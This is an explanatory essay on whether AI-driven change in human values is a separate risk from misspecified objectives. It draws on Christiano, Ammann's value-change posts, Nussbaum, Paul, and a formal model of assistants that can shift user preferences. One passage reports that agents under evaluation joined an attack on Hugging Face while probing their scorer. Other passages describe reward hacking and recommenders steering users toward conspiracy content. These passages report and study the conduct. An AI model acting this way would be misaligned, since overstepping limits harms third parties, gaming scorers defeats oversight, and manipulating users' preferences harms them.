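# Is AI-driven change in human values a separate risk from misspecified objectives, and what does the answer mean for research?

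## What misspecified objectives and value change mean, and how to tell them apart

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment try to make AI systems act according to what people intend or value. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the worry behind this work to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In this view, harm comes from a gap between the purposes people have and the purpose they give the machine.

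A second worry is that people who take advice from AI systems and arrange their lives around them may come to value different things, even when the systems carry out every request. Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate danger or a less obvious form of the first. If it is a form of the first, people who work on better objectives are already working on it, but if it is separate, it may need other researchers.

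### The terms

A misspecified objective is a goal, reward or training signal that differs from what the designers or users intended. For example, a call centre may want its staff to solve customers' problems but pay them for short calls, so they learn to hang up. In AI, this can happen in two ways. In reward hacking, developers reward the wrong thing, as the call centre does, and the system collects the reward without doing the job. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may look fine in training, but the system learns a different goal that also fits the training examples. Checking the training signal alone therefore cannot show that a system has the right objective. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this point with an analogy in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), saying that although evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, it would be wrong to describe a person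 as having an incentive to maximise it.

Intent alignment is Christiano's narrow sense of alignment, in which the AI is trying to do what its user wants. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when she really prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because he was trying to do what she wanted and was only wrong about what that was. The 2018 post calls this property "alignment". In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano used the more specific name, which helps distinguish his sense from wider ones.

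Values are the lasting principles by which a person judges what matters. Suppose Anna visits her elderly mother every week because she thinks grown children owe their parents care. That principle is a value. Her wish to go on Sunday rather than Saturday is a preference. Her idea that the train takes an hour is a belief, which a new timetable could correct without changing what she cares about.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction between values and preferences that matters for machines. Mathematically, a preference only ranks two options, without giving a reason for the ranking. Values are concepts such as honesty or health, which both describe a thing and judge it, and people construct their preferences from them. In the paper's model of a decision, a person first evaluates the options under each value separately, then weighs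 the results against one another as far as she can, and then chooses.

Many AI systems that learn from human behaviour skip the earlier stages and work backwards from the choice. The most common model in this work, Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability that a person makes choice c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

U is the utility the person assigns to an outcome, E is the expectation given her beliefs, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always chooses the best option. Suppose Anna stops going on Sundays. The model can fit her new behaviour with a lower β (she is tired and distracted), a different expectation (she has heard that the Sunday trains are unreliable), or a new U. If U is new, she may have come to like Saturdays, or she may no longer think she owes her mother anything. Only this last explanation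 is a change in values, and a record of her choices does not distinguish it from the others.

Value change is any change in what a person or a society values, good or bad. Anna's values would change, for example, if she came to think that paying for a good nurse settles what she owes. Großmann gives historical examples: views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common some decades ago and that people may no longer accept today. Those views changed without AI, and many people are glad they did. To call value change a risk, we need some way to tell bad changes from good ones. Nora Ammann proposes asking whether the process respected the person's self-determination. The computer engineer Wei Dai calls the harmful kind "value corruption".

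### Four questions that people run together

Suppose a video app trains its recommendation system to maximize minutes watched. A teenager uses the app for two years and ends up caring mainly about status.

We can ask what caused the harm and whether a better objective would remove it, and the two answers may differ. The wrong objective caused the teenager's harm, at least in part, and a better one two years ago might have prevented it. But a better objective today, one that faithfully gives her what she wants, would keep serving her videos about status, because she now wants them. Conversely, a town's habits may drift under the influence of many apps, none of them badly designed, and a careful assistant might slow that drift even though no objective caused it.

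The size of the risk from value change is a different question from whether it is separate from misspecified objectives, since a separate risk or a variety of another risk could be large or small. Dai and Christiano agree that harmful value change is a real problem, but Dai thinks it is comparable to badly motivated AI, while Christiano guessed that work on it might achieve a tenth as much as work on badly motivated AI.

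It can make sense to work on a smaller problem before a larger one if the smaller one is easier to fix or the chance to fix it may pass sooner. Großmann argues that society should invest now in its own resilience, because a solution to alignment may never arrive and waiting for it delays measures that people already need. Someone could accept that argument and still think that misspecified objectives are a much greater danger than value change.

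### The correct-objective test

Of these questions, the one about a better objective bears most directly on whether value change is a separate risk. It can serve as a test: would the harm remain if the system pursued exactly the objective its designers and users intended? We call this the correct-objective test, though the name is not an established one. The test gives unstable answers until we settle a few things about it.

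The imagined system must have the same knowledge and skill as the real one, so that the test changes only its motives. Christiano likewise treats alignment as a matter of an assistant's motives, separate from what it knows or can do. If we also imagined that the system made no errors, hardly any harm would remain, and we would learn only that an all-knowing helper would do well.

We must also specify the intention before we look at the result. Großmann observes that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. A critic can therefore describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of that year, the system did what people wanted. If Transformers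 later contributed to some disaster, a critic who judged only by consequences would have to say the system had been misaligned all along. Großmann compares the case with negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known at the time.

When people's values have changed, they may approve in hindsight of something they would once have objected to. Großmann uses the phrase "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values people later use to evaluate it. If Anna approves in December of something that would have dismayed her in January, asking her in December will not reveal a problem. The test therefore has to start from what she intended in January. This gives the earlier Anna some authority over the later one, which is open to dispute, since people sometimes change their values because they have learned something.

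Last, designers and users may intend different things. A company may want its viewers to watch more, while the viewers want to be informed. By the definition above, an objective that departs from either intention is misspecified, but the two cases call for different responses. If the company already has the objective it wanted, better engineering will not help the viewers much, but pressure from customers or the law might.

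The test sorts cases by objective. Adding whether anyone's values changed gives four cells.

| | Values unchanged | Values changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective right** | An AI system helps to design a drug, and a later pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related protein interaction | An assistant plans Anna's weeks as she asked, and she gradually stops thinking that she owes her mother care |
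| **Objective wrong** | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation | A video feed maximises engagement, and its viewers come to prize whatever holds their attention |

In Großmann's drug case, the system does what the pharmaceutical company wants, and the work is harmless given what anybody knows at the time. Then a new pathogen makes the same knowledge dangerous. No objective was wrong and nobody's values changed, so a harm can occur even with a correct objective without being a case of value change. The correct-objective test can rule out a bad objective as the explanation, but it can't show what the explanation is.

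A recent case illustrates a wrong objective with no change in human values. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents under evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked. METR did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, so the claim that their objective was wrong is an inference from what they pursued.

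The video feed is designed on the assumption that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find in many papers on recommender systems. People click on plenty of things they would not call rewarding, so the objective is wrong from the start. Whether such feeds also change users' values, and not just their habits, is an empirical question. Where they do, under the correct-objective test, the harm comes from the misspecified objective, and value change is how that objective causes it.

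The whole dispute depends on the last cell, which holds the case of Anna and her assistant. Suppose the assistant is honest, does not flatter her, and helps her get through her week, as she asked. It presents every commitment as a block of time that leaves less for other things, because that is how people plan a week. After a year of thinking about her mother this way, Anna has started to see the visits as one appointment among others. She never asked for this change, and no designer intended it. The case is invented, so it shows only that a case could belong in this cell, not how many real ones do.

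A sceptic will reply that Anna's real intention included remaining the sort of daughter she was, so the assistant had the wrong objective after all. The strength of this reply depends on what one takes the objective to be. Großmann cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets of alignment. The assistant followed Anna's instructions fully but arguably failed by the values she held in January. The more the intended objective includes, the fewer cases remain in this cell.

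I do not think the cell ever becomes completely empty, though. An assistant could have Anna's values as its target, try hard to protect them, and still wear them down because it understood too little about how people change.

 Christiano allows for exactly this when he writes that an aligned AI can make "moral or psychological errors".

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Whether Anna's case is an alignment failure depends on which definition of alignment one uses. The broad one comes from Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, an article on the reference site Arbital. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of work on the subject. He uses alignment as the name for all research on how to build very capable AI systems so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". If running such a system leaves people with worse values,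 the outcome is bad and alignment has failed. This is true by definition, and no experiment could bear on it. (The definition covers only "sufficiently advanced" systems, so a planning assistant of the present day may fall outside it.)

The Arbital article defends the wide scope by comparing AI development to civil engineering. Nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge. Likewise, the article treats building an advanced AI and getting good outcomes from it as part of the same task.

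Christiano's definition is deliberately narrower. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing and leaves out "figuring out which thing is right". An assistant that tries to do what Anna wants is therefore aligned even if it corrupts her values by mistake. Christiano does not conclude that the mistake is harmless. He calls a broader definition defensible but likes it less because it includes many subproblems he considers much less urgent, and because those subproblems probably need "totally different techniques". A reader could accept either reason without the other, since the first concerns which problems to work on first and the second concerns how to solve them.

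Both definitions have problems. Großmann objects that if harmful outcomes count as evidence of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure and nobody can test for it independently. A system may do harm by accident even though it is aligned, or happen to do none even though it is misaligned. The narrow definition avoids that objection, but Christiano himself calls it "extremely imprecise" because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and "what H wants", where H is the human operator, is even less clear. If what Anna wants includes keeping her values intact, then an assistant that doesn't try to protect them is misaligned even in the narrow sense.

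### What is left once the wording is settled

Anna's developers would face the same question under either definition of alignment, which is whether there are two problems that need different kinds of work. The broad definition would place both problems within alignment, while the narrow one would place one of them outside it.

Developers have familiar tools for correcting a misspecified objective. They can change what they reward, train the system on people's comparisons of its answers or on written principles, and then check whether it learned what they meant. Großmann doubts that any of these tools can give general guarantees, but they are at least designed to correct the fault. If the assistant already pursues what Anna asked for, they have nothing obvious to correct. Her developers would need to find out how long use affects what people care about. Großmann similarly recommends assessing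 possible effects on society during training, monitoring the actual effects after release, and having developers and affected institutions ready to respond together.

The remedies may differ less than this suggests. On Christiano's account, an intent-aligned assistant also tries to clarify the user's preferences in the way she wants. It decides whether to ask her by weighing how important the matter is, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. Such an assistant might ask Anna whether she minds what is happening to her Sundays, in which case ordinary alignment work would provide much of the protection without extra work. But the assistant would have to notice the change while it was still under way, and Anna would have to care about it. Christiano grants that an aligned system may misjudge when to interrupt and fail to ask a question it should have asked.

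Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change the target instead. They point out that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change, and propose aligning general-purpose assistants with the normative ideal of a good assistant, under standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on. Those standards could include a rule against reshaping a client's priorities without being asked. Anna's case would then move down a row in the table, because an assistant that eroded her sense of duty would be departing from its intended objective, and the usual tools for correcting such departures would apply.

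Writing such a rule is the hard part. A rule against influencing anyone's values would forbid an assistant from recommending a good novel or presenting the other side of a moral argument, so the developers would have to specify which changes the assistant should avoid causing.

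## Nora Ammann's proposal: which changes in values count as harm

Developers who want a rule against corrupting people's values need a way to distinguish corruption from maturing or being persuaded by an argument. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, offers one in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts she began on the forum LessWrong in October 2023. She claims that alignment must include ensuring that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly affect how they change.

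### Whether values really change

The claim that values are malleable needs defending because standard expected utility theory assumes that a rational agent has one fixed ranking of outcomes. Ammann notes that, under this assumption, any change in the ranking has to count as a loss or a failure of rationality.

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, counts replacing a value, adding one and reinterpreting one as real changes. A meat-eater who comes to think that animals matter morally replaces one value with another. Someone who has always prized courage may add compassion to it. A woman who took honesty to mean not saying false things may decide that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Ammann considers these changes real because they affect how the person reasons and acts, and because they could have gone differently. For example, a child who hates violence might become a pacifist,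 or might conclude that only a strong state can keep violence down. If both paths are open to him, it is hard to maintain that he had his adult values all along.

Her main argument is that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they have never considered. Better contraception changed attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs may change attitudes to parenthood. People don't have views about things they have no concept of, so when they form one, their values have changed.

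Some readers of the series reject this. One argues that people by definition don't want to lose their terminal values, which they hold as ends in themselves, and that only instrumental values, which they hold as means to something else, should ever change. Ammann had anticipated the objection. Suppose a man wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates. When he learns that it is empty, he stops wanting it, but his deeper values haven't changed. On this view, a man who comes to love poetry may likewise have only found a new way to get pleasure. Ammann replies that one can always posit a deeper, constant value behind a change, so the theory fits every case and predicts nothing. For example, knowing that a man seeks pleasure doesn't tell us whether he will take up poetry or jazz.

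This counts against the theory as a description of human psychology, but the reader was making a claim about what people should want, and conceded that actual people's values drift and that people confuse the two kinds of value. They also conceded that preferences about how to organise society should change over time, guided by fixed "meta-values" about how other values may change. But Ammann is looking for such a standard, and someone who thinks terminal values should never change could accept hers and call it a terminal value.

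The disagreement matters more to an engineer who hopes to identify people's terminal values and protect only those. People value eating as a way to stay alive and also for its own sake, and, as another reader pointed out, many have never asked themselves which reason applies to them. If the engineer classifies such cases wrongly, the result is lock-in, which means that present values are fixed and people can't later improve on them.

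### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann argues for her second premise with two examples. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that a friend who loves it hears something he is missing. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and eventually he loves jazz as much as she does. Elsa starts out equally indifferent. She joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make all its members love it, and she comes to love it too.

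Most people will find Elsa's case troubling and Daniel's fine, and the reason can't be the love of jazz, which they share. A change in values also changes the standard by which the person judges it, as it would for Anna. This is another reason Ammann looks at how the change came about, which one can assess without choosing between the old standard and the new one. She takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions (a fair election can still produce a bad government).

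Ammann's criterion is the degree of self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods exploited her psychology and undermined her ability to choose after that. Daniel also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls proleptic reasons, which are based on a value that one can so far only partly appreciate.

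In Ammann's harder case, Finley has no view about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but they had no earlier inkling of interest in jazz to follow up, and the system served the company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. Ammann judges this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The case of Anna, whose planning assistant led her to see visits to her mother as appointments, is similar. She could have stopped using the assistant at any time, but she hadn't noticed how it was changing her. The criterion is therefore least decisive about the kind of change that ordinary AI products seem most likely to cause.

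Ammann's account also needs a threshold for harm. One reader observed that people take on the values of almost every social group they join, at first as a pretense and later sincerely, and that this is mostly harmless. If so, few ordinary changes in values resemble Daniel's, and a strict standard would wrongly count most of them as harmful. Ammann calls her account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education. Those tests will be difficult because parents shape the values of children who are too young to direct the change themselves.

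Some bad changes also pass the test. Suppose Daniel had brought the same patient curiosity to a racist movement and come to share its contempt for other people. He would have directed that change just as fully. Ammann accepts this result because she separates the legitimacy of a change from its moral goodness. But it means "illegitimate" can't replace Wei Dai's broader term "value corruption".

### Preferences that adapt to a bad situation

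The cult set out to change Elsa, but people's wants can also change for the worse when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour (Elster, 2016). He calls preferences adaptive when people adjust what they want to what they can get. He presents this as a problem for the kind of utilitarianism that measures welfare by whether people get what they want. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm because he doesn't want them, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster points out that if preferences adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, and a duty to satisfy them would give no guidance at all. The same duty would give an AI assistant no guidance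 if its user adapted to whatever it offered.

The fox suffered no brainwashing, so Ammann's criterion applies to him only if self-determination requires decent options as well as freedom from pressure.

In *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, describes real people in the fox's position. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme set out to raise their awareness, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked about the biggest change,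 they said they were cleaner now.

Nussbaum places her view between two extremes. Subjective welfarism gives all existing preferences equal weight, so it would leave Jayamma's wages as they are. Platonism ignores what people want and goes by an independent account of the good, so it would disregard that the village women are happy with the improvements and wouldn't choose to go back. Nussbaum starts from a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, including being healthy and safe from violence, and gives people's desires a supporting role.

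The village is a difficult case for Ammann because few people would call the change there illegitimate, yet the women resemble Finley more than Daniel. Officials decided to change what the women wanted, and the women, as far as Nussbaum reports, did not sense beforehand that they were missing anything. One could say that their values never changed, since they would always have preferred clean water and only lacked information. If their values did change, Ammann could reply that the programme left the women more able to direct their lives, but she would then be judging the change partly by its results.

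Nussbaum argues that any purely procedural standard we could accept will be "so laden with normative values that it collapses" into a substantive account of the good. This objection is partly right about Ammann's account, because we need a view of what good judgement requires to say that the cult damaged Elsa's judgement and the programme improved the villagers'. Still, Ammann's account assumes much less about the good life than Nussbaum's list does, which is an advantage for a company whose assistant serves people of many faiths and political views. But it is not neutral, and a community that prizes obedience to tradition would object to it.

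### Changes that nobody can undo

The requirement that a person stay able to stop or redirect the change raises a different difficulty, because some changes are irreversible. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person deeply, often including her values, in ways she can't foresee. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul asks her audience to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All their friends and relatives have already done it and say it is the best thing ever. In the version on Oxford University Press's blog, the friends add that they would never go back and that a mere human couldn't understand why.

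Their enthusiasm is weak evidence because becoming vampires produced it. In a passage from her book reproduced by The Marginalian (2017), Paul makes the general point that a person may be as unable to know her later self as to know somebody else. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* raises a related puzzle about deciding whether to have a child. A prospective parent could choose by her present values or by those she expects to have afterwards, and the two may lead to different choices.

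Parenthood is a problem for Ammann's criterion. New parents can't foresee how they will change and can't turn back, but hardly anyone thinks the change in their values is illegitimate. Ammann uses Paul's cases, such as parenthood, mainly to show that values are malleable. If the changes in those cases are also legitimate, the ability to turn back can't be strictly necessary for legitimacy.

A reader of the series made a similar point using the example of a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. The reader suggested that a change could be acceptable, even without a way to correct its course, if the person endorses it now and would still endorse it after learning more and thinking longer. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that each person has a single idealised self, or that anyone could know what that self would endorse. She admitted that her criterion has "limited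 ambition". It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She accepts such losses because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse ones.

The reader's proposal is better than relying on approval in hindsight, which would excuse the cult as soon as Elsa loved jazz. Its useful part is that the person endorses the change in advance. A patient under anaesthetic can't halt an operation, but she agreed to it beforehand, and most people think that is enough to make it acceptable. Ammann could likewise accept informed consent in place of the ability to stop. Paul's vampire example raises the question of how informed that consent must be, since people evidently choose to become parents with quite little information.

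Consent in advance can also set a person against her later self. The LessWrong user erratio describes a thought experiment in which Gandhi could take a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing his other values. He refuses because he doesn't want his future self to do things he now abhors. In a variant that a reader put to Ammann, each pill makes him only one per cent more like a mass murderer and earns him a million dollars, but it also makes him more likely to take the next one. Suppose Gandhi takes one pill and signs a legal agreement that restrains his future self, who then wants to be free of it. The reader did not know whether this arrangement was legitimate.

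Ammann's criterion gives no answer either, because both Gandhis can appeal to self-determination. The correct-objective test sides with the earlier person, but only by stipulation. Ammann says that she favours legitimacy from an "intertemporal perspective", which suggests that both selves count, but she gives no way of weighing them. (A long chain of small changes, each of them endorsed at the time, would make the conflict harder still.)

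### How AI systems could cause or prevent change

Ammann's third premise concerns AI's influence on values. Values usually change when people reflect, learn things or have new experiences. AI systems already select much of what people see, and AI personal assistants increasingly help people decide what to do.

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann explains how such a system could change values illegitimately. She starts from performative power, which measures how much a firm that runs an algorithm can change the behaviour of the people who use it. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner introduced the measure in 2022. On the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site, they illustrate it with an app that predicts traffic and recommends routes. The firm has performative power in a city if changing the app's recommendations would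 change the traffic there.

A forecaster that can't influence people can improve only by learning from past data, but one that can influence them can also improve by steering them towards what it predicts. When it is predicting what people want, steering them means changing what they want. In Ammann's example, an assistant that has to guess what its user would like to eat could improve its record by narrowing her tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries. This could happen without anyone intending it, but she would have had little say in the change, and her tastes would be poorer.

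The evidence that this already happens is thin. Ammann cites studies in which recommendation platforms made content or viewing more uniform, but similar viewing habits don't imply similar values, and she grants that some of the change may not be in values. One of her three references for the effect, by Chechkin and colleagues (2007), is a mathematics monograph that uses "homogenization" in an unrelated sense. A commenter on the post argued that most recommenders only select the next item a user is likely to engage with, without planning to change the user, and that clickbait may even make users less predictable. Ammann largely agreed, and attributed the pressure towards predictability partly to the commercial setting in which firms use these systems.

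The other failure Ammann describes, preventing legitimate change, happens through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. What people value directs their attention, and putting a number on a value narrows that attention. A teacher who judges pupils by their grade averages will pay less attention to curiosity or a sense of civic duty, so she is less likely to notice that the averages leave them out. The longer she relies on the averages, the harder they become to correct. Ammann doesn't want to abolish grades, which let a school compare results in mathematics and history, but she thinks people should know what they give up by using them.

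AI systems could strengthen this effect because they apply explicit criteria thoroughly. Suppose a firm uses one to screen job applications. A human screener might realise from an odd application that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. The AI system passes over whatever the criteria don't cover, so the firm's idea of a good candidate stops developing. Something similar could happen to a person who asks an assistant for a new hobby, if the assistant only suggests things that suit the values they already have.

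Nobody's values have got worse in these cases, so Ammann needs a reason to call them harmful, and she takes one from John Stuart Mill. Mill argued that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they are probably wrong about some of it now. They should therefore protect their freedom to change their minds, even while they act on their best current view. Mill was defending free speech, but later commentators extended the argument to people's plans for their lives. The argument assumes that people can be mistaken about values. Whether they can is a question of metaethics, which Wei Dai presses in his dispute with Christiano.

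### Whether a correct objective would prevent the harm

The burger case looks like a misspecified objective, because the user wanted help with dinner and the developers rewarded correct guesses. Whether the hiring case is one too depends on how one describes the firm's intention. If the firm intended the system to apply its written criteria, the objective was right and the harm remains. If it intended to hire good people, a system that never reveals a fault in the criteria falls short of that intention.

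A commenter on Ammann's account of recommenders argued that the problem would remain even if the firm were entirely benevolent and its designers wanted just what its users wanted. The designers would still have to specify which changes in values the system may cause, and they would get this wrong because nobody knows how to do it. They would then train the system by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to earn reward over time. The system would treat the user as part of its environment and learn to move her values to wherever the reward is highest. The commenter classes this as reward hacking. On this view, illegitimate value change comes from a misspecified objective, but developers can't correct the objective without something like the theory Ammann is trying to supply.

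In her reply, Ammann questioned where to draw the boundary of the optimising system. If AI speeds up and connects a whole economy, the economy might push people's values in a profitable direction even though no single system in it aims to. Correcting one assistant's objective would do little about that.

As a partial safeguard for the single assistant, the reader suggested judging its actions by the values the user would have had without it. This would limit the damage, but the reader acknowledged that it might also rule out good changes that would not have happened without the assistant.

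## A formal model of an assistant that can change its user's preferences

If an assistant's actions can change what its user wants, its designers have to decide which of her wants it should serve. They could go by what she wants at the start, at each moment, or at the end, or by the values she would have had without the assistant. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight such choices in a mathematical model. They find that each one either encourages changes the user may not want or makes the assistant so cautious that it often does nothing.

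### Adding the user to the model

Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action a in the current state s, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps. When the system is an assistant, R represents what the user wants, and in the standard model R never changes.

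Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, θ, and give each θ its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can score well by one θ and badly by another. The rule for moving to the next step covers the user as well as the world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that the world will be in state sₜ₊₁ and the user in state θₜ₊₁ at the next step, given their current states and the assistant's action. An action can therefore change what the user will want as well as what is on her screen. The paper calls the whole model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP.

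θ covers more than values. It includes anything about the user that affects how she scores a step, such as her beliefs, her mood or how tired she is. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a new belief as a new preference, but current techniques for learning what people want cannot reliably separate the two. An example of a changed θ is therefore not automatically an example of changed values.

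The paper measures influence against a baseline in which the assistant does nothing at every step. The assistant influences the user if the probability distribution over the course her θ takes differs from the one under that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the user, whether or not the system is aiming at the change. Suppose a designer rewards an assistant only for acting as randomly as possible, and random actions happen to change people's preferences. By this definition, the objective creates an incentive for influence, although most people would call the result a side effect.

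### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob initially has no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step, his assistant can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

Each exposure scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by the preferences he has as a conspiracy theorist, regardless of which he holds when it happens. For doing nothing, we can use the payoffs from a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix, which are +10 by his original preferences and −100 by his changed ones.

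Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 100 by Bob's original preferences, and constant exposure scores −1,000. By his changed preferences, doing nothing scores −1,000 and constant exposure scores 1,000. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every θ the user could reach.

Many people will say that the changed Bob's preferences shouldn't count because the assistant produced them. The appendix gives an example with the same scores and transitions about Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she scores it at +100 and would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Some readers will find the trainer paternalistic, but others who side with the earlier Bob will side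 with the later Diana. A formula that uses only the scores and transitions has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so for those who side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana, it gets one of the cases wrong. The cases differ in how the change comes about, which Ammann's criterion addresses, and in whether it does the person any good, but the numbers include neither difference.

### Scoring by the moment or by the start

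One natural objective scores each step by the preferences the user has at that step. The paper calls it the real-time objective. For Bob, who starts with his original preferences, it gives these totals:

| Horizon | Do nothing at every step | Show the content at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 3 × 10 = 30 | −100 + 2 × 100 = 100 |
| 10 steps | 10 × 10 = 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |

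From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The first exposure costs 100, but every later one earns 100 because he now likes what he sees. (A table in the appendix lists the influence as optimal at every horizon, which doesn't fit these numbers or the paper's main text.)

Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement learning pursue something close to this objective, because their reward is usually a click or some other sign of engagement from the user as she is at that moment. This concern predates the DR-MDP. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping such systems short-sighted, so that they would have no reason to change people for the sake of later rewards. In 2022, Carroll, with Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, ran simulations in which a system used past behaviour to infer users' preferences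 and how those preferences change. The 2024 paper still left open whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

The totals of 800 and 100 show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if we can add up the scores of his earlier and later selves on one scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example that casts doubt on this assumption. In her original state, a user gives 5 to a step on which the assistant does nothing and 0 to a step on which it influences her. In her changed state, the scores are 25 and 20. In both states, she would rather the assistant did nothing. But over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 in total, while influencing her until the last step earns 185, because she gives higher scores once she has changed. The real-time objective is wrong here, since it favours a policy that she opposes both before and after the change.

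Designers could instead score every step by the preferences the user had at the start. The assistant then leaves the original Bob's preferences alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it starts, it keeps showing him the content. If he somehow returns to his old self and wants it to stop, the assistant will change him back. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because a locked-in Bob will keep asking for the same thing. A therapy chatbot could do similar damage if it learned its user's preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought.

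An assistant with the initial-preference objective can also cause people to lose the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a user named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he dislikes it. Under this objective, the assistant should keep encouraging him forever, even though he now scores each step of his new life at −10.

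Derek is an awkward case for the correct-objective test, because his assistant pursues exactly what he intended at the start. If his unhappiness is a harm, a correct objective does not prevent it. He accepted unhappiness for the sake of his ambition, so one could argue that nobody has wronged him. But he accepted it before he knew what it was like, just as L. A. Paul's prospective parents and vampires choose before they know what their new lives will be like.

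### The remaining six objectives

The table sets out all eight objectives and the best policy for Bob under each, over ten steps.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Show the content |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Show the content |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Do nothing, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
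| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at that step if the assistant had done nothing | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at that step, but the assistant may not alter the course of his preferences | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Those he has at that step, with no regard for later steps | Do nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the designer's pick |
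| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have, each of which must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Do nothing |

The final objective has some appeal because people often judge best in hindsight. But it constrains the assistant even less than the real-time objective does, because it ignores the earlier Bob's preferences. Even with a single step, the best policy is to show him the content, because this changes him and he then scores it at 100, whereas he would have scored being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles how developers train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers.

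The natural-shifts objective, the safeguard that Ammann's reader suggested, avoids freezing people as they are, but it doesn't protect Derek. Left alone, he would never try poetry and would keep his ambition, so the assistant serves the ambition and pushes him into a life he dislikes. The objective also doesn't reward helping someone develop further than she would have by herself. The constrained version protects Derek by forbidding any influence, but in most of the paper's examples the assistant's only option is then to do nothing. Such a constraint would make little sense for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change people.

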